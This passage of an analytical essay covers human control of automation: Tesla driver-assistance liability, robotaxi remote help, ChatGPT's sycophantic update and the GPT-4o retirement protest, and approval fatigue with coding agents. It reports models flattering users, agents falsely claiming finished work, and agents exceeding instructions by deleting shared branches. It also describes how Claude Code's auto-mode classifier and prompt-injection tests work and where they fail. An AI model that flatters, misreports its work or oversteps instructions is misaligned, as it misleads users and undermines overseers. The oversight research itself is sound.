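Manufacturers also have a safety argument. If fear of lawsuits leads them to fill cars with annoying alarms, more drivers may switch the assistance off, and some will have crashes that it would have prevented. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages firms to make safer products (Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*), though neither side can easily prove its prediction.

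The victims' lawyers argue that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. The wider evidence gives them some support, because carelessness alone is a poor explanation for 211 crashes of the same type when people adapt to weak checks so predictably. Tesla could also change two million cars with a software update, while drivers have no comparable way to change their behavior together. Tesla's position is strongest where a driver deliberately defeats the check, since no reasonable design will stop everybody.

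Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. In the Key Largo case, two parties could be, and the jury held both McGee and Tesla responsible. Dividing the blame seems right, whatever one thinks of the amount. Benavides had neither bought the car nor agreed to its terms of use, and it would be odd if her family's claim depended on treating either McGee or Tesla as the only cause.

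Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal (2026)), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court above hers. In July, the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) reported that three state attorneys general had asked that court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce them to about $130 million. In November, Tesla was still urging the judges to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

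### FSD in late 2026

Attention has since moved from Autopilot to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which American drivers can subscribe to for $99 a month. Since 2024 Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes, which is harder to get around by nudging the steering wheel. But Tesla warns in its manual that this monitoring doesn't work when something covers the camera, when the light is poor, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

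On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash can't yet count as evidence about the software.

NHTSA has two larger FSD investigations under way. One covers about 3.2 million cars and concerns whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras and warns the driver in time to respond. In March 2026, the agency raised it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The agency had reports of nine relevant incidents, one of them fatal, according to Just Auto. The other investigation began in October 2025 with 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong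 side of the road. Those incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

A third investigation, into a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app, ended in Tesla's favour. NHTSA closed it in April 2026 after finding about 100 crashes, all without injuries and mostly at low speed (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)).

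European regulators have paid more attention to the name. Germany's transport ministry called it misleading, and Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". The Dutch regulator gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026, and the European Union may vote on wider approval in December at the earliest.

### Robotaxis and traffic cones

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). Passengers can look away without misusing the car, because nobody expects them to watch the road. They choose the destination and can ask the car to pull over, and the company is responsible for the rest.

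Robotaxi companies still employ people to help with the steering. When a Waymo car meets something it can't resolve, such as an unclear road closure, it sends a request to a member of staff. That person looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, and the software continues driving. This is remote supervisory control. Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's rival Cruise, said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote help for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time.

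Remote staff can train for the job and work in shifts, which is better than relying on a tired owner on the way home. But a few staff look after many cars, and this works only while the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat the dark lights as four-way stops, but many asked staff for confirmation first. The requests piled up and cars stood still in the junctions. A software error can also repeat in every car. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining Waymo's fix for cars that had broken the rules around school buses, because most of the incidents had happened after the update (CBT News).

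People in the street have even less say than passengers. In the summer of 2023, San Francisco activists calling themselves Safe Street Rebel found they could disable a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped, turned on its hazard lights and stayed there until somebody removed the cone. The tactic cost nothing and did no damage, although Waymo called it vandalism. The activists objected to robotaxis that blocked buses and fire engines, and wanted to influence a vote by state regulators on whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides throughout the city at all hours.

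The regulators approved the expansion that August. Two months later, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her along the road. California's motor vehicle department then suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. The cones had not led to a suspension. Cruise could still test cars in the state with a driver on board, but it later chose to pause those operations.

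## ChatGPT: uses nobody planned, and a model shaped by its users' reactions

The San Francisco activists could stop a driverless car with a traffic cone, but they couldn't change how it drove. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can change how it answers because OpenAI trains new versions partly on their reactions, though hardly any users set out to do this.

### What people use it for

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", and it had more than a million registered users within five days. By July 2025 about 700 million accounts were active each week, equal in number to nearly a tenth of the world's adults. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at over a billion.

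*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what people do with ChatGPT. All but one of its seven authors worked for OpenAI. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details from the messages, which no researcher read, and a language model then sorted them into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

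About 29 percent of messages asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring, a training plan or how-to advice. By mid-2025, writing and seeking information accounted for about 24 percent each. Two-thirds of the writing requests involved working on text the user supplied, such as editing or translating it. Programming made up only 4.2 percent. Messages about paid work fell from 47 to 27 percent of the total in a year, although their number more than tripled.

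Only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders had put therapy and companionship first, but it drew on posts from sites such as Reddit, where few people mention routine uses such as translating an email. Still, 1.9 percent may be too low. The sample left out minors, deleted conversations and everyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and people probably delete or withhold their most private conversations more often than routine ones. A request for advice about a quarrel might also count as practical guidance. The-geek.ru's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь* reports that internal OpenAI documents described by The New York Times put life advice at about 15 percent of conversations, nearly half of it about relationships.

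OpenAI now publishes monthly figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which leave out company accounts and its coding agent, Codex. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compares them with the earlier study:

| Share of messages | Study, July 2024 | Study, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, June 2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
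| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.2% |

OpenAI sorted the messages with the same instructions both times, yet the two series differ by almost six percentage points on information seeking in mid-2025. Different sampling methods may explain some of the difference. In September 2026 practical guidance was still the largest topic, at 28.1 percent, and work accounted for 32.2 percent of messages, up from 27 percent in the earlier study. Because the two series don't match on information seeking, it would be rash to call that increase a recovery.

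Outsiders can't easily check either series. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) is a separate study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It uses OpenAI's categories because the only population-wide figures are in those categories.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI expected in 2022. The words "research preview" suggest a trial from which the company hoped to learn, rather than a tutor and adviser for a tenth of the world's adults. Minitel's planners had named the uses they wanted, but ChatGPT accepted any text and came with no such list, so almost nothing people typed into it could go against a plan. People also kept finding new uses for it. Chatterji and colleagues found that people sent more messages the longer they had been using ChatGPT, partly, they think, because users slowly discover what existing models can do. Six months after signing up, people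 had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, rather than with risks to people asking for advice on, say, whether to leave a job or a marriage.

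### From a thumbs-up to a different model

ChatGPT's underlying model doesn't change at the moment somebody rates an answer. Any change comes with a later version, after several steps.

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, software scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many prompts, this changes the model's general manner as well as particular answers.

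The score combines several reward signals. According to OpenAI, they cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. Evidence of what users like includes their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody has rated the new answers the model produces during training, so developers commonly train a second model on past ratings and use its predictions as the score.

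OpenAI hasn't published how it weighs the signals. In the simplest arrangement, the score would be

R = (1 − w)q + wu

where q is the quality of an answer, u is how much users would like it, and w is the weight given to their liking. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. To use invented numbers, a frank answer might have a quality of 0.9 and a liking of 0.4, and a flattering answer 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The order switches at 0.375. Nobody has to decide that the model should flatter people, and the two answers are the same in both cases. A developer only has to give the ratings a little more weight than before. The new version then gives flattering answers more often, including to people who have never pressed either button.

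Ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people give them straight away. A user may enjoy praise for a bad plan and see the harm only months later, when nobody goes back to change the rating. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement about the episode described below, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Personal advice can also feel good without helping. According to the-geek.ru, OpenAI has found that ChatGPT's advice about relationships can strengthen the emotions a user arrives with. Tesla had a comparable problem when it checked for a hand on the steering wheel because it couldn't measure the driver's attention.

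### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. The company expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

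OpenAI traced the fault to several changes combined in one update. They involved user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent training data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This in effect increased w in the formula.

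The tests before launch should have caught this, but the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test scores and user feedback over their impression. The decision is a good example of Winner's point about instruments.

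Another weakness of the trial with users was that it measured approval, using ratings and side-by-side preferences, when the training had just rewarded approval. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well on such a test, so a good result was weak evidence that its answers were good.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, which the company worded cautiously. The assessment doesn't describe any experiment that removed the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but kept the other changes, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery came from that signal and how much from the rest of the update.

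Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to announce even small updates, and to hold back a model whose behaviour seemed wrong even if the measurements looked good. It also looks for flattery in real conversations. According to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, outside contractors grade users' chats and describe the weaknesses of the answers so that later versions agree with people less readily.

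### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours people were protesting on X under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

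The dispute continued because users could select GPT-4o and still get answers from another model. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February, 641 days after its release. Posts under the hashtag peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The dates come from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

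*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 6 percent did both. One user had a companion called Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. More than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

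Lai also examined whether the loss of choice turned disappointment into protest. Of the posts that mentioned this loss, 27.7 percent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts, but they were not clearly more likely to express grief. Rights language appeared in 51.6 percent of the posts that called the change "forced" or something similar, though there were only 31 of them. Part of the link may come from vocabulary, since people use similar words to complain about losing a choice and to talk about rights.

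Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A smaller relative of the disputed model, GPT-4o mini, did the coding, and Wu's checks on its reliability are incomplete. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could give up to two:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
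| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

Of the posts that made a demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42 percent for access to the model, and only about 1 percent for compensation or a similar remedy.

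Neither study can show what ChatGPT's users in general thought, because both collected posts that used a slogan for keeping the model. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly users in mid-2025. Many users who were attached to the model, and many who preferred GPT-5, may never have posted anything.

People also disagree about how much weight the protest deserves. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading it as grief rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, GPT-4o partly produced its users' wish to keep it, so that wish isn't independent evidence that the model was good for them. But the same is true of many attachments. People who campaign to save a local pub have usually spent a lot of time in it,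 and people don't ignore them for that reason. Complaints about short notice also don't depend on whether the attachment was healthy.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators may have to set limits on such models before many people become attached to them. This is another case of Collingridge's dilemma, but here users' affection makes the technology hard to change, whereas Collingridge mostly considered investment and habit.

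### How much say users have

Minitel's users changed what the network was for, but their conversations didn't retrain the programs that carried them. ChatGPT's users also find uses that nobody planned, and their reactions can change how the system responds to everybody. Someone who presses thumbs-up under a kind answer means only to approve of that answer, but the rating can contribute to a model that praises a stranger's foolish investment. This is drift in Winner's sense, but it is harder to notice. The Skolt herders could see the reindeer running away from their snowmobiles, while a person who rates an answer never sees the changes the rating contributes to.

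The ratings also don't represent all users equally. People who use ChatGPT more have more chances to rate it, and they may want different things from it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that small talk was the main category whose share grew with heavier use. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI corrects for this. If it doesn't, the preferences of people who like to chat will count for more than those of people who ask one question and leave.

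Users may have influenced the model's character more without trying to than by campaigning. In April, people who pressed a button may have helped to change the answers that hundreds of millions received. In August, thousands of people campaigned for a particular model and got about six more months of it.

Users may not be steering the model at all, because OpenAI decides what to train it on. The company added the thumbs signal, chose how much weight to give it, launched the update despite its testers' doubts and reversed it within days. It also accepts responsibility for interpreting feedback correctly. On this view, users influence the model the way the air temperature in a room influences the heating, while the company sets the thermostat.

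I would be convinced by that comparison if OpenAI had used ratings only to measure how well it was doing.

OpenAI also used users' reactions to define what a good answer was, so what it measured helped to set the target. Commercial pressure works in the same direction. A company that sells subscriptions can't ignore for long what its customers enjoy, just as the French administration found it hard to do without the revenue from messaging. Even so, OpenAI could have kept the old weights in April, and it has since paid people to make the model less agreeable.

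The objection is therefore right about control and wrong only if it means that users have no effect. To steer, people need to be able to choose a direction, see the result and correct it. A single user can do this within a conversation, for example by asking for blunt criticism, but can do very little to steer the model itself. Users can't see the reward signals, and the tone of an answer may be their only evidence that something has changed. They can opt out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations, which Cnews.cz notes is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. But opting out applies only to new conversations, and it withdraws users' influence without letting them direct it.

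Organised users can do more if the company has no strong reason to resist. Minitel's subscribers got rid of a feature they disliked, but the administration lost little by removing it. The #keep4o campaigners' demand conflicted with OpenAI's stated aims, because the company had described reduced emotional reliance on the chatbot as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

Wu recommends that companies disclose major changes, allow reasonable time for a transition and offer some way to preserve retired models. Software developers who build on OpenAI's models can already use dated versions that stay the same. When Wu wrote, the latest dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, which was not the one many protesters had come to know. A fixed version would protect its users from the effects of other people's ratings, but it would also preserve faults, such as the flattery in the version of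 25 April 2025.

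## Coding agents: from approving each step to watching and interrupting

A coding agent writes and changes software for its user. It also runs commands on the user's computer, so a mistake can delete files or publish secrets, whereas ChatGPT's flattery did harm only if somebody acted on it. The most detailed data on how people supervise these agents are about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. University researchers have also surveyed developers who use a wider range of agents, or logged their work.

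### One turn of work

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a booking website shows the wrong date to customers abroad. The agent searches the project and reads the files that handle dates. If the developer has asked for a plan, the agent proposes one, such as storing every time in a single time zone, and waits for an answer. It then edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It reports what it changed, and the developer's next message starts another turn.

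Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The developer can also interrupt the agent while it works and type a correction.

In the some 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns, and each user message sets off about ten actions on average. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. More than 45 percent of the agents' actions in it were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A single line can rename a file or erase a folder, and the two may look much alike to someone in a hurry.

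Developers also need to check the agent's final report. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 41 percent said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

People change how they supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

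Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Someone who has approved every command has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of steps pass without intervening. But a session has several turns, so if interruptions were spread evenly, a rate of 9 percent per turn would mean at least one interruption in almost a third of four-turn sessions.

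The study reports the two trends separately, so it can't show that the people who approve everything automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users may watch closely while others don't. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The default settings also pushed beginners towards manual approval.

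Other data suggest that users correct agents mostly between turns, and only occasionally by interrupting them. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5 percent of turns, but in another 45.7 percent the user's message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Their volunteers were early adopters, and about 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code, so this is only a partial check on Anthropic's figures. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that 69.2 percent interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 52.3 percent checked the result at the end.

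People mostly intervene to correct the direction of the agent's work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. Interrupting suits the first two problems, which develop over minutes, but it is a poor defence against a command that deletes a database in a second.

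Programmers can often undo a mistake, since most keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions customers' agents took through its programming interface were irreversible (sending an email to a client, for example). Claude classified the actions, and it could not always tell real ones from tests.

Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval before acting. Baumann and colleagues describe agents as rarely asking for clarification, but both findings can be true because interruptions are also rare. Neither shows whether the agents asked at the right moments. A coding agent has to judge for itself when it is unsure, whereas the MIT manipulator arm worked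 to a limit that a person had set.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

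Careful programmers are only slightly less likely than others to approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of an agent's code often did so for at least one kind of action, compared with 67 percent of the rest. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, the figure was 70 percent, compared with 43 percent among those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

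Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic therefore inserted a harmful command to test whether users were reading them.

It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever they clicked. Anthropic also put the same commands to its automated check. The published totals imply this breakdown:

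| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the commands, and the automated check blocked 89 percent. Together they would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, so people who approve by habit add almost no protection beyond the check.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each person saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts that day. Perhaps they already had a habit of approving prompts, or couldn't tell what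 the command would do.

They also had little reason to worry, since the project wasn't theirs and the environment existed only for the study. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where less can go wrong. The same people might have looked more carefully at a command to be run on their employer's live database. The 13.6 percent is therefore probably too low for developers protecting something of their own, though nobody has measured by how much.

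People did much better in a quite different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions.

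They had only 18 decisions to make, the prompts described each action in plain words, and unwanted actions were common enough to give people a reason to keep looking. Coding agents usually offer less help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval screens and finds that the most common kind, a raw command on a single line, gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

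### Do people steer better by judging plans?

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and covers what the developer cares about most. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give the user more information than a bare command.

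Plans also match how people already divide the work. According to Anthropic, people make about 70 percent of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Wu and colleagues similarly found, across several agents, that fewer developers gave the agent a lot of freedom in planning than in any of the 10 other kinds of development work they studied.

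However, a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement. People can find more to dislike in a plan than in a command, and sending a plan back wastes little work because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. Nobody in these studies planted a dangerous step in a plan to see how many people would notice, which would be the proper comparison with the 1,053 testers.

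Judging a plan also takes knowledge. Anthropic had Claude rate how well users seemed to understand each task. Sessions with apparent novices succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or above. The comparison accounted for the type and estimated value of the work. Claude may have rated people as more expert partly because their sessions went well, but a user who understands a task can plausibly spot a bad approach.

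A good plan can also leave room for a harmful step. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have wanted to remove only local copies. A plan to "delete old branches" would have sounded fine. Agents also choose many commands in response to errors, long after the user has approved the plan.

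Reviewing plans therefore seems a better way to choose the agent's direction, but it can't replace a check on risky commands. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish between a user who refuses one command and one who rejects the whole approach. A single "no" button doesn't show which the user meant, so the agent may look for another way to do something the user never wanted.

Rules set in advance did worse in Yan's experiment. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of unrequested actions. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

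### An automated check becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial on 24 March 2026 and offered it to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept their setting, and anyone could switch back.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking. Most other actions go to a classifier, a Claude model that allows or blocks them. It looks at the user's messages and the proposed action but ignores the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. After a block, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row,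 or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them. In a second test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

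Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. But many users were skipping some or all of those approvals, so for them the classifier replaced very little human review. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

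Users had started approving permission requests as a formality, and Anthropic redesigned the product around that habit. Tesla had a similar problem when drivers learned to nudge the wheel, but its recall added checks on the driver, whereas Anthropic had a program do most of the checking. Anthropic's approach is defensible for routine commands, because a developer may face hundreds of prompts a day while a driver has only one road to watch.

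Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells agents that work unattended for hours. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, but it also published several unfavourable numbers, including the 17 percent. Simon Willison, an independent developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that constantly asking for approval doesn't keep people safe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also notes that the classifier let 11 percent of the planted commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation.

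The supporting evidence from real use is weaker than the experimental evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

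Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with its own automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review. Even with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09 percent of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result, and the test is little help in judging what the classifier adds.

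Automatic review moves the user up Sheridan and Verplank's scale, to the levels at which the computer acts first and the person finds out afterwards. The user still sets the goal and can still read the changes and interrupt. But the classifier now decides what the user's instructions permit, and both it and the agent run on models from the same company, so they might misread an instruction in the same way. As Bainbridge would have predicted, the user gets only the cases the machine couldn't settle, and may not have been following the work when they arrive.

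Responsibility for mistakes is also less clear in auto mode. When a developer approves a command that destroys a database, there is a record that a person agreed to it, though that record is a little unfair to the developer if the prompt was unreadable. In auto mode, the same command may run without anyone approving it. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when those actions make high-stakes changes to live systems.

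On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to notify administrators of large organisations before changing their default. Its published evidence came from Claude Code, but Anthropic had warned in February that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort.

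## OpenClaw: personal agents that users assemble themselves

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that links a language model to a person's messages, files and accounts. A user can text it a request, and it will answer email, edit documents or browse the web. Users make more decisions themselves than they do with Claude Code, where Anthropic decides how the agent asks for permission and users choose among the settings it offers. OpenClaw's users pick the model, decide what it may access, and can rewrite any part of the program.

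### How it works

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, and the user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. It passes each message to a language model, usually one hosted by a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The model replies with text or a command, such as one to search the user's inbox. OpenClaw carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

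OpenClaw can also start work without a message, by waking the model at intervals to check whether anything is due. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who discovered they were paying for 48 of these checks a day. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the software is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life.

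Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, sometimes with scripts to run. People who can't program can write a skill because the instructions are in ordinary language. Users share thousands of skills on a site called ClawHub, and Willison warns that the scripts can steal cryptocurrency. When Cisco's security researchers tested one skill by an outside developer, it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge.

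The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It went through three more names before he settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. One of them, Clawdbot, was a play on "Claude" and drew trademark complaints from Anthropic. By early March, 247,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and programmers had made 47,700 copies to modify. By August it had more than 370,000 stars, though a star is only a bookmark and is weak evidence of use. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

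### What users made of it

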